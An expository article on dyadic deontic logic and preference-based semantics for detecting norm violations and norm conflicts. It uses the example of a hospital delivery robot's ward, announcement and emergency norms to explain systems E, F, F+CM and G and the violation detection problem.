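# Dyadic deontic logic for detecting norm violations and norm conflicts in autonomous agents

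## Norms, agents and the limits of unconditional obligation

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It became a field of symbolic logic with Georg Henrik von Wright's work of 1951. Dyadic deontic logic is the part that deals with conditional obligations. Its basic statement, O(B|A), means that B is obligatory given A. Many rules for software agents and robots have this form, and the logic can be used to state them precisely enough for a program to decide whether an agent followed them.

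An agent, for this purpose, is a computer system that senses its environment, acts on it, and controls its own actions without a person's direct intervention. That is roughly the classical definition that Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling (2003), in *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, take over from earlier work. A hospital delivery robot would qualify. Suppose the hospital gives it three norms:

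- The robot ought not to enter the ward (the ward norm).
- If it does enter the ward, it ought to announce itself (the announcement norm).
- In an emergency, it ought to enter the ward (the emergency norm).

A nurse would have no trouble with these. Putting them into logic turns out to be surprisingly hard.

### What it means to check an agent

Checking the robot requires three inputs: the norms, the facts (such as whether there was an emergency and which room is the ward), and a record of what the robot did. The checker works out what the robot ought to have done, compares that with the record, and reports compliance, a violation or a norm conflict. A norm conflict is a possible situation in which keeping one norm means breaking another, or makes it impossible to use a permission. A designer can search for conflicts before the robot makes its first delivery, since the search doesn't need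 a record of conduct. Searching early is useful because even a perfectly obedient robot cannot keep two norms that exclude each other.

Norms differ from the constraints that programmers usually write. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, illustrate the difference using databases. One hard constraint is that a person's age never decreases, so a personnel database that shows an age going down contains an error. A library's rule that borrowers return books within three weeks is a soft constraint, because the library has no control over borrowers and some books come back late. Part of the system's purpose is to record the late ones. The paper sketches a library specification in which a special proposition becomes true when a borrower fails to return a book, and a further rule attaches to that proposition a duty to pay a two-dollar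 fine.

The hospital could turn the ward norm into a hard constraint by locking the door, and for some rules that is the better engineering. But the lock would also keep the robot out in an emergency, and if the lock failed, the specification would contain no rule for a robot that had got inside. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, conclude more generally that norms are soft constraints, so somebody has to monitor the agents and deal with violations. They add that permissions fit the constraint model worst of all. A permission to use a lift, for example, rules out nothing that the robot might do.

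The same article defines a normative multi-agent system, the kind of system in which such norms operate, as a group of interacting agents together with one or more sets of explicit norms that the agents can decide whether to follow. The norms also specify how, and how far, the agents may change them. The definition assumes nothing about how an agent works internally, so a checker can apply the same norms to a hand-written program, a trained model or a human porter.

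### Norms and the obligations they give rise to

The announcement norm exists even while the robot is charging in the basement, but the robot has no obligation to announce itself until it enters the ward. An obligation in force is what an agent ought to do in a given situation. It follows from the norms and the facts together, and logicians call this derivation detachment. A checker reports a violation when it finds an obligation in force and conduct that makes the content of that obligation false.

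Traditional deontic logic blurs this distinction because its formulas express the obligations and permissions that hold in a context but not the norms behind them. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, consider this limitation obvious when the task is to reason about the norms themselves. There is also a philosophical reason to keep norms and obligations apart. A norm resembles a command, which is neither true nor false, whereas a statement such as "under the hospital's norms, the robot ought to leave the ward" is true or false. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, report that the mainstream approach treats deontic formulas as statements of the second kind, which describe what a body of norms requires. On this reading, translating a norm into logic means writing down a statement that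 is true because the norm exists.

Such statements mainly use three notions, obligation, prohibition and permission, and the first is enough to define the other two. If Op means "it is obligatory that p" and ¬p means "not p", then p is forbidden when its negation is obligatory (O¬p) and permissible when its negation is not obligatory (¬O¬p, or Pp for short). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces the scheme to Ockham and Leibniz, and to an older analogy with necessity and possibility.

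The usual definition of permission, on which an act is permissible exactly when it is not forbidden, combines two claims that von Wright (1967) distinguishes in *Deontic Logics*. The first is that whatever is permissible is not forbidden, which hardly anyone would deny. The second is that whatever is not forbidden is permissible, a principle that a legal system may adopt or decline. Suppose the hospital's norms contain nothing about filming patients. Under the usual definition, a checker will classify filming as permissible because no norm forbids it. A designer who wants the agent to ask first in such cases has to add that requirement.

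### Standard deontic logic

The best-known formal system built on these notions is standard deontic logic, which has a one-place operator, O, that applies to a single sentence. Broersen and colleagues call the name a misnomer, since logicians no longer regard the system as a standard. The system remains the natural place to begin because it is simple and its failures explain the design of later systems.

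Its semantics starts from a set of possible worlds. A world's ideal alternatives are the worlds in which everything obligatory in that world comes about. Op is true in a world when p is true in all its ideal alternatives, and Pp is true when p is true in at least one. The only further requirement is that every world has at least one ideal alternative.

The proof system adds two axioms and a rule to ordinary propositional logic. The formula p → q means "if p then q" and is false only when p is true and q is false.

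- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its first part is too, then so is its second part.
- D: Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is obligatory together with its negation.
- The rule of necessitation: if p is a theorem, Op is a theorem.

Axiom D follows from the requirement of at least one ideal alternative. If Op and O¬p were both true, then p and ¬p would both be true in that alternative, which is impossible. The axiom therefore rules out contradictory obligations as a matter of logic. This is a strong assumption, since people do promise to be in two places at noon. Hilpinen and McNamara (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, treat the resulting pair of obligations as a coherent, if unhappy, state of affairs. In standard deontic logic the pair is a contradiction, from which every formula follows. A checker built on the system could detect that something had gone wrong, but it could not represent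 the clash as a situation the robot might be in.

Standard deontic logic handles violations better. It has no axiom that derives p from Op, and the actual situation need not be among the ideal ones, so "p is obligatory, and not p" is consistent. McNamara (2010), in *Supplement to Deontic Logic*, gives this as the standard condition for a violation and notes that von Wright's first system could not express it. Standard deontic logic is therefore enough for a checker to detect violations of unconditional norms. If the hospital had only the ward norm, O¬w, and the record contained w (the robot entered), the checker could immediately conclude that the robot had violated the norm.

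Most of the problems discussed below come from a derived principle that passes obligation down to every logical consequence. If p → q is a theorem, then so is O(p → q) by necessitation, and so is Op → Oq by K. The best-known oddity this produces is Ross's paradox, named after the Danish jurist Alf Ross, in which if you ought to mail a letter, then you ought to mail it or burn it. Meyer and colleagues argue that most such oddities are harmless when the aim is to specify a computer system, and for a checker that seems right in Ross's case. Someone who burns the letter satisfies "mail it or burn it" but still violates "mail it", and the checker reports the violation. Meyer and colleagues make an exception for duties that arise when another duty has been broken, such as the robot's announcement norm.

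### Three norms and a one-place operator

If a stands for "the robot announces itself" and e for "there is an emergency", there are two obvious ways to write the announcement norm, but neither works. The obligation operator O can apply to the whole conditional, O(w → a), or only to its second part, w → Oa. Von Wright tried the first in 1951, and the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior discussed the second in 1955.

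Suppose the announcement norm is written as O(w → a), meaning that it ought to be that, if the robot enters the ward, it announces itself. A conditional with a false first part is true, so ¬w entails w → a. Obligation passes down to consequences, so the ward norm O¬w already entails O(w → a), which makes the announcement norm redundant. Worse, ¬w also entails w → ¬a, so the ward norm also yields O(w → ¬a), meaning that it ought to be that, if the robot enters, it does not announce itself. The same derivation works if ¬a is replaced with "it blocks the fire exit". In terms of the semantics, the robot stays out of the ward in every ideal situation, so any claim about what it does "if it enters" is true there because it never enters.

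Suppose the robot breaks the ward norm and enters. It violates O(w → a) if it enters silently and O(w → ¬a), which is equally in force, if it announces itself. The checker therefore has no basis for ranking a robot that gave warning above one that did not, even though the purpose of the announcement norm was to distinguish them.

The formula w → Oa means that if the robot enters, it is obligated to announce itself. As long as the robot stays out, w is false and the formula is true whatever comes after the arrow, so w → O¬a is also true. A designer reviewing the specification while the robot stands in the corridor could not tell a rule requiring an announcement from a rule forbidding one. Prior raised the general difficulty in 1954, and it became known as the paradox of derived obligation. In Hilpinen and McNamara's version, if I have not promised to meet you, it would be true that promising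 to meet you commits me to not meeting you.

Once the robot is in the ward, w → Oa gives the wanted result, Oa. But O¬w is still in force, so in every ideal situation the robot stays outside and announces itself. Pigozzi and van der Torre find the same flaw in a parallel example about a man who ought not to eat fast food. Strengthening the "if" so that the conditional must hold in every possible situation stops it from being trivially true but does not remove this flaw.

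The emergency norm fails more seriously. If it is written as e → Ow, the norms alone imply that there is no emergency, because O¬w implies ¬Ow by axiom D, and ¬Ow implies ¬e. When an emergency does occur, the norms contradict the facts, so every formula becomes derivable and the checker's verdicts are worthless. Writing the norm as O(e → w) avoids the contradiction, but by K it combines with O¬w to give O¬e, which says that there ought to be no emergency. That conclusion is reasonable, but it does not help a robot facing an emergency, because O¬w still holds and Ow cannot be derived.

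These failures arise because standard deontic logic only divides situations into ideal ones and all the rest. Under the ward norm, the robot is not in the ward in any ideal situation, yet the other two norms are about what should happen when it is there or needs to be. To express those two norms, a logic must also compare non-ideal situations. Entering with an announcement is better than entering without one, and in an emergency entering is better than staying out. According to Hilpinen and McNamara, almost all deontic logicians agree that no combination of a one-place operator with the plain conditional can capture duties of this kind. The puzzle that did most to persuade them, published by Roderick Chisholm in 1963, is about a man who fails to help his neighbours.

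### A two-place operator

Von Wright had proposed a remedy some years before Chisholm's puzzle, in a short 1956 reply to Prior. He made the condition part of the operator. O(B|A), which he wrote with a slash, is a single unit modelled on conditional probability, and its meaning is not built from a separate "if" and "ought". Conditional permission follows the old pattern, with P(B|A) short for ¬O(¬B|A). An unconditional obligation becomes the special case in which the condition is a tautology, a sentence true in every situation, written ⊤. The robot's norms then become O(¬w|⊤), O(a|w) and O(w|e).

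The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival approach that keeps the one-place operator and replaces the plain conditional with a subtler one. It differs from the dyadic approach mainly on when a conditional duty gives rise to an obligation in force. The dyadic approach allows this inference less readily.

Whether dyadic notation helps depends on which inferences the axioms allow, as von Wright's later system shows. In the system he published in 1964 and restated in 1967, a duty that holds given "A or C" also holds given A and given C. Since ⊤ is equivalent to "e or not e", the ward norm O(¬w|⊤) yields O(¬w|e). Together with O(w|e), this obliges the robot both to enter and not to enter in an emergency, and the axioms then imply that nothing is permissible in an emergency. The set of norms is consistent, unlike its one-place version, but the robot is no better off. Von Wright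 acknowledged in 1967 that the familiar paradoxes reappear in the dyadic system, and he thought a sound semantic foundation was urgently needed.

Sven Danielsson in 1968 and Bengt Hansson in 1969 interpreted the two-place operator by ranking situations from better to worse. On this reading, O(B|A) is true when B holds in all the best situations in which A holds. According to Spohn, Hansson criticised dyadic systems that consisted only of axioms and proposed three that began from semantics, the third of which used a preference relation. Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, describes the change as relaxing the old division of worlds into good and bad to allow grades in between. With such a ranking, a duty that holds in general need not hold under every more specific condition, so O(¬w|⊤) no longer yields O(¬w|e), and the ward norm and the emergency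 norm can both hold.

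## Conditional obligation defined by a ranking of possible situations

Hansson's 1969 paper treated a conditional obligation as what one ought to do once its condition is a fact, even if the condition ought never to have happened. In that case, one tries to "make the best out of the sad circumstances" (Hansson, quoted by Pigozzi and van der Torre). Ranking the possible situations makes this idea precise.

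### Preference models

A preference model, in Parent's notation, is a triple (W, ≽, v). W is a non-empty set of possible situations, which logicians usually call worlds. The relation ≽ compares them, and x ≽ y means "x is at least as good as y". The valuation v fixes which basic sentences are true in each situation. If x ≽ y but not y ≽ x, then x is strictly better than y. If x ≽ y and y ≽ x, they are equally good, and if neither holds, they are incomparable.

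Let best(A) stand for the set of the best situations in which A is true. The truth conditions are then:

- O(B|A) is true when B is true in every situation in best(A).
- P(B|A) is true when B is true in at least one situation in best(A).

P(B|A) is short for ¬O(¬B|A), so B is permitted given A exactly when at least one of the best A-situations has B. An unconditional obligation, O(B|⊤), holds when all of the best situations overall have B. These situations have the same role as the ideal alternatives in standard deontic logic.

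Neither truth condition mentions the robot's actual situation, so within a given model O(a|w) is true in every situation or in none. The ranking represents the norms, and only the condition represents the facts. To find out what the robot ought to do once it has entered the ward in an emergency, a checker evaluates obligations with the condition e ∧ w, where ∧ means "and".

### The robot's ranking

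The three basic sentences w (the robot enters the ward), a (it announces itself) and e (there is an emergency) can each be true or false, which makes eight possible situations. The following ranking sorts them into three grades.

| Grade | What happens | In symbols | Situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No emergency, and the robot stays out | ¬e ∧ ¬w | 2 |
| Second | The robot enters and announces itself | w ∧ a | 2 |
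| Third | The robot enters silently | w ∧ ¬a | 2 |
| Third | There is an emergency, and the robot stays out | e ∧ ¬w | 2 |

All three norms are true in this model:

- **The ward norm, O(¬w|⊤).** The best situations overall are the two in the first grade, and the robot is outside the ward in both.
- **The announcement norm, O(a|w).** The first grade drops out because the robot doesn't enter there. The best remaining situations are the two in the second grade, and the robot announces itself in both.
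- **The emergency norm, O(w|e).** The first grade drops out again, this time because it contains no emergency. The best emergency situation is the one in which the robot enters and announces itself, so w is true in it.

The model also implies other obligations and permissions. In an emergency, the robot ought to announce itself, since O(a|e) is true. In the corridor on an ordinary day, it may make announcements or keep quiet, because the first grade contains one situation of each kind.

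Some of these extra verdicts come from the choice of ranking, not from the norms. Suppose the robot's loudspeaker breaks during an emergency. The open situations are now those with e ∧ ¬a, in which the robot either enters silently or stays out. Both are in the third grade, so both are permissible, and O(w|e ∧ ¬a) is false. If the designer moves "emergency, stays out" down to a fourth grade, the three norms remain true but O(w|e ∧ ¬a) becomes true. The norms alone therefore imply neither that the robot ought to enter when its loudspeaker is broken nor that it may stay out. A designer who picks one of these rankings makes that decision for the hospital, perhaps without noticing.

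### Two readings of "best"

"Best" can mean maximal or optimal. A situation is maximal among the A-situations if none of them is strictly better than it, and optimal if it is at least as good as every one of them. Every optimal situation is maximal, but a maximal situation is not optimal if another A-situation is incomparable with it. The two readings coincide if the ranking is total, meaning that any two situations are comparable, as is the case with the robot's three grades.

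Gaps appear easily when a designer builds the ranking from the norms. In the teaching slides *Normative Multi-Agent Systems Part II*, Parent lists the norms that each situation violates and counts x as better than y when y violates every norm that x violates and at least one more. This method works well for the ward norm and the announcement norm. Staying out violates neither, entering with an announcement violates one, and entering silently violates both.

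This fails once the emergency norm is included. In an emergency, entering with an announcement violates the ward norm and staying out violates the emergency norm. Neither list of violated norms contains the other, so the two situations are incomparable. On the maximal reading, both are best and the robot may do either, so the emergency norm no longer obliges it to enter. The optimal reading gives a worse result. No emergency situation is best, so "B is true in every best situation" holds for any B, and given an emergency the robot ought to enter, ought to stay out and ought to do anything else.

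Deontic logicians have used both readings, often without distinguishing them. According to Parent, Hansson used the maximal reading and the Swedish logician Lennart Åqvist used the optimal one. The maximal reading seems safer for a checker, because a gap in the ranking then leads it to permit too much instead of returning a meaningless verdict.

### Systems E, F, F+CM and G

Åqvist reconstructed Hansson's three systems as E, F and G. His language adds the operator □A ("A is settled", meaning that A is true in all situations) and allows one obligation to occur inside another, which Hansson had forbidden. *A Note on Nesting in Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Belanyek, Grossi and van der Hoek, 2017) proved that in G every nested formula is equivalent to one without nesting, so Hansson's ban did not reduce expressive power. Parent added the intermediate system F+CM in 2014.

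Each system in the table contains all the theorems of the one above it. The conditions are those for the maximal reading.

| System | Condition on the ranking | Characteristic axiom |
|---|---|---|
| E | None | Identity and Sh, among others |
| F | Limited: if A is possible, there is a best A-situation | D* (no conflict) |
| F+CM | Smooth: every A-situation is either a best one or strictly worse than a best one | Cautious monotony |
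| G | Smooth, transitive and total | Rational monotony |

A ranking is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. G does not require totality on the optimal reading. Parent collects the proofs that each system is sound and complete, meaning that it proves exactly the formulas true in every model that meets its condition. The robot's ranking meets all the conditions in the table, so every axiom below is true in it.

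System E is the weakest. Four of its axioms are mostly routine: obligations under the same condition combine as in axiom K of standard deontic logic, settled facts are obligatory under any condition, equivalent conditions create the same obligations, and a true conditional obligation is settled. The other two axioms are more substantive.

The identity axiom is O(A|A). One instance is O(w|w), meaning that given that the robot enters the ward, it ought to enter the ward. This is trivially true because the best situations in which the robot enters are all situations in which it enters. But it sounds wrong as a statement about duty, and logicians have argued at length about whether to accept the axiom, which Hansson defended. The axiom also affects how a checker must look for violations.

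The formula Sh, O(C|A ∧ B) → O(B → C|A), moves part of the condition into the content of the obligation. It is named after Shoham, who seems to have been the first to discuss it. With ⊤, w and a in place of A, B and C, the announcement norm, O(a|w), implies O(w → a|⊤). This means that it ought to be that, if the robot enters, it announces itself. Because the converse of Sh is not valid, the announcement norm avoids the problem it had in standard deontic logic. The formula O(w → ¬a|⊤) is still true, because the robot never enters in the best situations, but it does not imply O(¬a|w), which is false in the robot's ranking.

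System F adds D*, which states that if A is possible and O(B|A) is true, then so is P(B|A). Emergencies are possible, so if the robot ought to enter in an emergency, it is also permitted to enter and cannot also be obligated to stay out. D* therefore rules out conflicting obligations under any condition that can occur, which is a serious problem for a checker that must also find conflicts.

Under cautious monotony, an obligation still holds when the agent complies with another one. Formally, O(B|A) and O(C|A) together imply O(C|A ∧ B). If the robot ought to enter and ought to announce itself in an emergency, then it still ought to announce itself in an emergency in which it has entered. The principle can fail in F, so it needs its own axiom. Take three situations, with x better than y and y better than z, but x and z incomparable. Let A be true in all three, B in x and z, and C in x only.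 The one best A-situation is x, so both obligations hold. If B is also given, y is ruled out and z is now among the best situations, because only y was better than it. Since C is false in z, O(C|A ∧ B) fails. Smoothness excludes such a ranking, because z is not a best A-situation and no best A-situation is better than it.

Rational monotony, the axiom that distinguishes G, is the corresponding principle for permissions: P(B|A) and O(C|A) imply O(C|A ∧ B). Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (HOL is higher-order logic), explain it as the principle that using a permission does not change one's other obligations. For example, if the robot may make an announcement in the corridor and ought to stay out of the ward, then it still ought to stay out of the ward if it makes an announcement.

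These axioms are useful when a program has only the list of norms and must work out what follows from it. A weaker system of axioms yields fewer conclusions, but they hold under a wider range of rankings. A designer who has a full ranking doesn't need the axioms, because the truth conditions already decide every formula.

### Strengthening the condition

None of the four systems validates strengthening the antecedent, the inference from O(B|A) to O(B|A ∧ C). The ward norm, for instance, does not carry over to emergencies, because the best emergency situations are not among the best situations overall. Adding a condition can exclude every situation on which an obligation depended, and what is obligatory then depends on the best situations that remain.

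The main attraction of the semantics is that it can handle two kinds of conditional at once, those that state exceptions and those that state duties following a violation. *Dyadic obligations* (2024) attributes the framework's early standing to this ability.

The drawback is that norms also fail to carry over to exceptional situations where they should still apply. Suppose the hospital adds a fourth norm, that the robot ought to keep its medicine drawer locked. Nobody would think an emergency suspends this norm. Yet "the drawer ought to be locked, given an emergency" does not follow from the four norms, even in G. Rational monotony would allow the inference only if emergencies were permissible, and none of the best situations is an emergency. The designer therefore has to state the drawer norm again for emergencies, and perhaps also for power cuts and fire drills.

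In *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, Parent (2026) illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher John Horty. The rules of etiquette are that one ought not to eat with one's fingers, ought to put one's napkin on one's lap, and ought to eat asparagus with one's fingers. A child who knows only the first rule will rightly apply it to asparagus too. A child who knows all three will drop the first rule for asparagus but still follow the napkin rule. People seem to strengthen a norm's condition until another norm conflicts with the result. Parent argues that without some such habit, obligations would be of little use as guides to action.

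Horty had a second objection, which also applies to the robot. From O(w|e), Sh gives O(e → w|⊤). Together with O(¬w|⊤), this yields O(¬e|⊤), which means there ought to be no emergency. The derivation uses only E, so it is valid in all four systems. The conclusion is tolerable for emergencies but absurd for asparagus, since the etiquette would then forbid anyone to serve it. It would be just as absurd for the hospital if the exception to the ward norm were "when a nurse calls the robot in", because the norms would then imply that nurses ought not to call.

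The obligation to have no emergencies disappears if an emergency in which the robot enters and announces itself ranks equal to an ordinary day on which it stays out. But the ward norm disappears too, because the robot is then inside the ward in one of the best situations overall. Parent calls this loss the drowning effect and points out that it hampers compliance checking, since a checker cannot report a violation of an obligation that the model does not contain. One could rewrite the norm as O(¬w|¬e), but then every further exception has to be added to the condition by hand.

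Parent's own proposal uses two rankings, one for how good a situation is and one for how normal it is. One norm overrides another if the two require incompatible things and the first has a more specific condition, unless meeting that condition already violates the other norm. A situation violates a norm only if no overriding norm applies there. One situation is at least as good as another if it violates only norms that the other also violates. Whether B is obligatory given A depends only on the most normal situations with A ∧ B and the most normal ones with A ∧ ¬B. B is obligatory if, among these, there is an A ∧ B situation that no A ∧ ¬B situation equals or betters.

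The robot's designer has to add the statement that there is normally no emergency. The ward norm then holds, because the comparison behind it excludes emergencies. The emergency norm also holds, and the drawer norm now extends to emergencies. The absence of emergencies is no longer obligatory, since an emergency that the robot handles correctly violates nothing. If the loudspeaker is broken, entering and staying out are both obligatory, because entering silently violates the announcement norm and staying out violates the emergency norm. Under the three-grade ranking, the robot was free to choose between them. This seems an improvement, but someone must state what is normal, and adding a norm can now cancel a conclusion that a program drew earlier.

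### Transitivity and the existence of a best situation

Rozplokhas (2024), in *LEGO-like Small Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics*, describes the transitivity and smoothness conditions as controversial when the ranking represents comparative goodness, and therefore considers the weaker systems E and F important for reasoning about norms.

The standard case against transitivity uses small differences. Parent's slides give the example of a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each as good as the next, although the first and last are not equally good. If betterness were transitive, equal goodness would be too, and the first and last cups would have to be equally good. Similarly, suppose the staff cannot tell a prompt delivery from one that is a minute late, or one minute late from two, but prefer prompt to two minutes late. The best deliveries are the prompt one and the one that is a minute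 late, because nothing is strictly better than either. So the robot ought not to be two minutes late, but it need not be prompt. If the delivery is not prompt, only the two late ones remain, and because they are equally good, being two minutes late becomes permissible. This violates rational monotony, because the robot lost an obligation by acting on a permission.

A weaker condition, the interval order, leaves room for such thresholds. It validates an axiom between F and G in strength: if an obligation holds given "A or B", then it holds given A or it holds given B. Parent and Benzmüller also examined Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion in population ethics, in which a series of plausible comparisons leads to a preference for a vast population with lives barely worth living. Some philosophers respond by giving up the transitivity of "better than" altogether. Parent and Benzmüller found with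 a theorem prover that requiring transitivity only of strict betterness is enough to avoid the contradiction, but the interval order does not avoid it.

This dispute matters less than one might expect to someone writing a specification. Parent reports that, on the maximal reading, transitivity alone adds no theorem to E, F or F+CM, and totality alone adds none either. Only the two together, in a smooth ranking, yield G and therefore rational monotony. A designer who sorts situations into numbered grades gets both properties automatically, but a ranking built from many separate comparisons of pairs may not have them.

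David Lewis, who developed a closely related semantics in the 1970s, rejected the other assumption, that there is always a best situation. Suppose that a shorter delay is always better, and that any delay above zero is possible but zero is not. For any delivery there is then a better one, so no delivery is best. The truth condition for O(B|A) then makes everything obligatory, including being an hour late. Lewis's alternative rule, which Danielsson and Bas van Fraassen also proposed, avoids this. It makes O(B|A) true if A is impossible, or if there is some situation with A ∧ B such that B is true in every A-situation at least as good as it. Every delivery at least as good as one that is thirty seconds late is less than a minute late, so being less than a minute late is obligatory and being an hour late is not. For rankings that are transitive and total, the logic of Lewis's rule is exactly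 G, whether or not best situations exist.

A checker that works with a finite set of situations will never encounter an endless series of improvements, but it may encounter a circle. A hospital committee that decides by majority vote can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, even though each member has an orderly ranking. Nothing in the circle is best, so everything becomes obligatory again. Rozplokhas proved that finite models are enough to characterise all four systems, and that in finite models the absence of circles of strict betterness can replace limitedness in the definition of F. A program can test for such circles before it evaluates any norms.

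## Reading a violation off the agent's behaviour

A ranking of situations determines what is obligatory under every condition, but a checker still has to pick the condition that fits the case. The basic test for a violation has three steps:

1. Fix the context, meaning the facts taken as settled when one asks what is obligatory.
2. Take the content of each norm and work out whether it is obligatory in that context.
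3. Compare the resulting obligations with the record. If the record makes the content of one of them false, report a violation.

Suppose the robot entered the ward on a day with no emergency, so the context is ¬e. The best situations without an emergency are the two in the first grade, and the robot is outside the ward in both, so O(¬w|¬e) is true. The record contains w, so the robot violated the ward norm.

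A checker with only the list of norms can reach the same verdict in F+CM. The ward norm and the emergency norm together imply O(¬e|⊤), the odd obligation that there be no emergency. From this and O(¬w|⊤), the checker can derive O(¬w|¬e) by cautious monotony.

In *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems*, Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent express a violation as a single formula, O(B|A) ∧ A ∧ ¬B, which means that the conditional obligation holds, its condition A is true and its content B is false. The stricter definition in *Automated Reasoning in Normative Detachment Structures with Ideal Conditions* (2018) also requires that the content could have been true in normatively ideal circumstances.

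The second step tests only the contents of the norms, because testing every derived obligation would bring back a fault of standard deontic logic. All four systems still make the logical consequences of an obligation obligatory, so if a robot announced its entry, the checker would report a second violation, for the announcement. van der Torre (1997), in *Reasoning about Obligations*, reports a similar complaint from Ramos and Fiadeiro, who wanted to check the design of office procedures. Ann ought to send John a budget and doesn't, so John does not receive it. If sending implies receiving, a logic that makes consequences obligatory yields two violations, although Ann committed only one.

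### The emergency false alarm

The choice of context can reverse the verdict. The table compares the empty context, ⊤, with a context that includes whether there was an emergency.

| What happened | Verdict in the empty context | Verdict in context e or ¬e |
|---|---|---|
| No emergency, robot stays out | Compliance | Compliance |
| No emergency, robot enters | Violation | Violation |
| Emergency, robot enters and announces itself | Violation | Compliance |
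| Emergency, robot stays out | Compliance | Violation |

When the robot answers an emergency, checking its behaviour in the empty context produces a false alarm, because O(¬w|⊤) is true and the robot is in the ward. The same check misses a real violation when the robot ignores an emergency. Both O(¬w|⊤) and O(w|e) are true in the model, so the logic is not at fault. The error comes from the checker, which used the obligation that holds when nothing is known about the day.

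The one-line formula for a violation, O(¬w|⊤) ∧ ⊤ ∧ w, has the same weakness because it is true during an emergency. A checker that uses it must also confirm that no more specific norm overrides the one it is testing. Several logics include this check. For example, *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) separates an overridden prohibition from a violated one, and Tan and van der Torre's *DefDiode* (1995) uses separate rankings for ideality and normality, as does Parent's later proposal.

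How much information the context should include depends on what "B is obligatory" means when nobody states a condition. Building on a remark by the logician David Makinson, Ciabattoni and colleagues distinguish three readings: obligatory given no information, given complete information, or given the information now available. They adopt the third. The first gives the false alarm, and they set the second aside as too demanding. For a checker, the second also has a worse defect, which appears as soon as the information includes what the agent did.

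### How a violation disappears

Since leaving out the emergency caused the false alarm, a programmer might decide to put the whole record into the context, including the robot's entry. The ward norm would then have to show up as O(¬w|w). In system F and anything stronger, this is false whenever w is possible:

1. O(w|w), by the identity axiom.
2. P(w|w), from line 1 by D*, because w is possible.
3. ¬O(¬w|w), from line 2, because P(w|w) is short for this formula.

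System E lacks D*, so O(w|w) and O(¬w|w) can both be true in it. This does not help, because everything is then obligatory given w.

Adding more of the record to the context makes the problem worse. If the robot entered silently on an ordinary day, the full record is ¬e ∧ w ∧ ¬a, and only one of the eight situations fits it. Everything true in that situation is then obligatory in this context, including the silent entry, so a checker built this way would never find a violation.

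Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, call this the violation detection problem. It is a serious problem for someone judging what the robot did, although defenders of the traditional semantics have dismissed O(A|A) as a harmless borderline case. O(A|A) may be harmless to someone deciding what to do next, since there is no point in advising a robot not to have entered.

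Hansson's example "you should not smoke, if you smoke" can be read in two ways. According to van der Torre, a person looking for advice hears an instruction to stop, while a judge hears that the smoker has broken a rule. The instruction is easy to express with a separate letter for each moment. If w₁ means that the robot is in the ward now and w₂ that it is there a minute later, O(¬w₂|w₁) means that it ought to leave, and identity does not interfere. But leaving does not undo the entry, so the judge's verdict must be represented another way. Parent and van der Torre point out that only the judge's reading makes sense for "you should not kill, if you kill".

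### Keeping the agent's choices out of the context

The simplest remedy is to keep the logic unchanged and restrict the context to facts that the agent did not choose. The context then includes the emergency but not the entry, as in the basic test.

Logics of agency make this distinction formally. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) uses a family of logics named after the phrase "see to it that". In these logics, something is settled at a given moment if no choice available to the agents at that moment, individually or together, could change it. For example, it is settled that today is Tuesday, but not whether I go to a concert tonight. The paper also separates duty checking, which derives an agent's obligations from norms and facts, from compliance checking, which tests whether a choice the agent is considering complies with them. The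 checker's second and third steps are divided similarly, except that the choice has already been made.

The settled facts change as time passes. Whether the robot enters is open until it goes through the door. The entry is then settled, so the checker includes it in the context when evaluating the robot's next choice, whether to announce itself. In the best situation where ¬e ∧ w holds, the robot announces itself, so silence is a further violation, of a duty that arises only because the robot went in. The checker has to save its verdict on the entry before changing the context, since O(¬w|¬e ∧ w) is false and the new context does not record that the entry was a violation.

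Whether a fact was settled or chosen also affects whether the checker should attribute a violation to the agent. If a porter pushes the robot into the ward, w is true but the robot did not choose it, so w belongs in the context from the start and the robot has violated nothing by being there. An agent can also bring about its own excuse. Parent and van der Torre describe a guest who has promised to attend a birthday party but doesn't want to go. She leaves her coffee machine on so that she will later have to rush home to prevent a disaster. Rushing home may be right once the danger exists, but leaving the machine on was already a violation. Similarly, a robot that set off the emergency alarm to get into the ward would pass the test for entering. To detect the violation, the checker must also test the choice to set off the alarm, in the context that held before the alarm.

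### Norms that survive their own violation

Another remedy is to change the logic so that the violating fact can safely enter the context. Parent and van der Torre propose an inference pattern that they call violation detection:

- **Violation detection:** from O(B|A), infer O(B|A ∧ ¬B).

Violation detection assumes that breaking an obligation does not cancel it, so a driver who exceeds the speed limit is still obliged to keep to it. For the robot, the checker infers O(¬w|w) from O(¬w|⊤), but F rules out O(¬w|w). Anyone who adopts violation detection must therefore give up identity or D*.

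One framework keeps the norms as an explicit list, separate from the facts. Each norm pairs a condition with the obligation that applies under it, and an operation takes the list and a context and returns the obligations in force. A violation is an obligation in the output whose negation follows from the context. Suppose the list contains (⊤, ¬w), which forbids the robot to be in the ward, and (w, a), which requires it to announce itself if it is there. When the context is w, the output contains both ¬w and a. The obligation ¬w contradicts the context, so the robot has violated the first norm. The obligation a does not, so the robot can still fulfil it by announcing itself.

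Rewards and reports of good conduct need a companion pattern:

- **Compliance detection:** from O(B|A), infer O(B|A ∧ B).

Fulfilling an obligation does not cancel it. The systems of the last section validate this pattern, but only because identity makes B obligatory given A ∧ B, even if nobody was ever obliged to bring B about. A robot that hums in the corridor therefore "ought to hum, given that it hums", and a checker cannot distinguish this from an obligation the robot has fulfilled.

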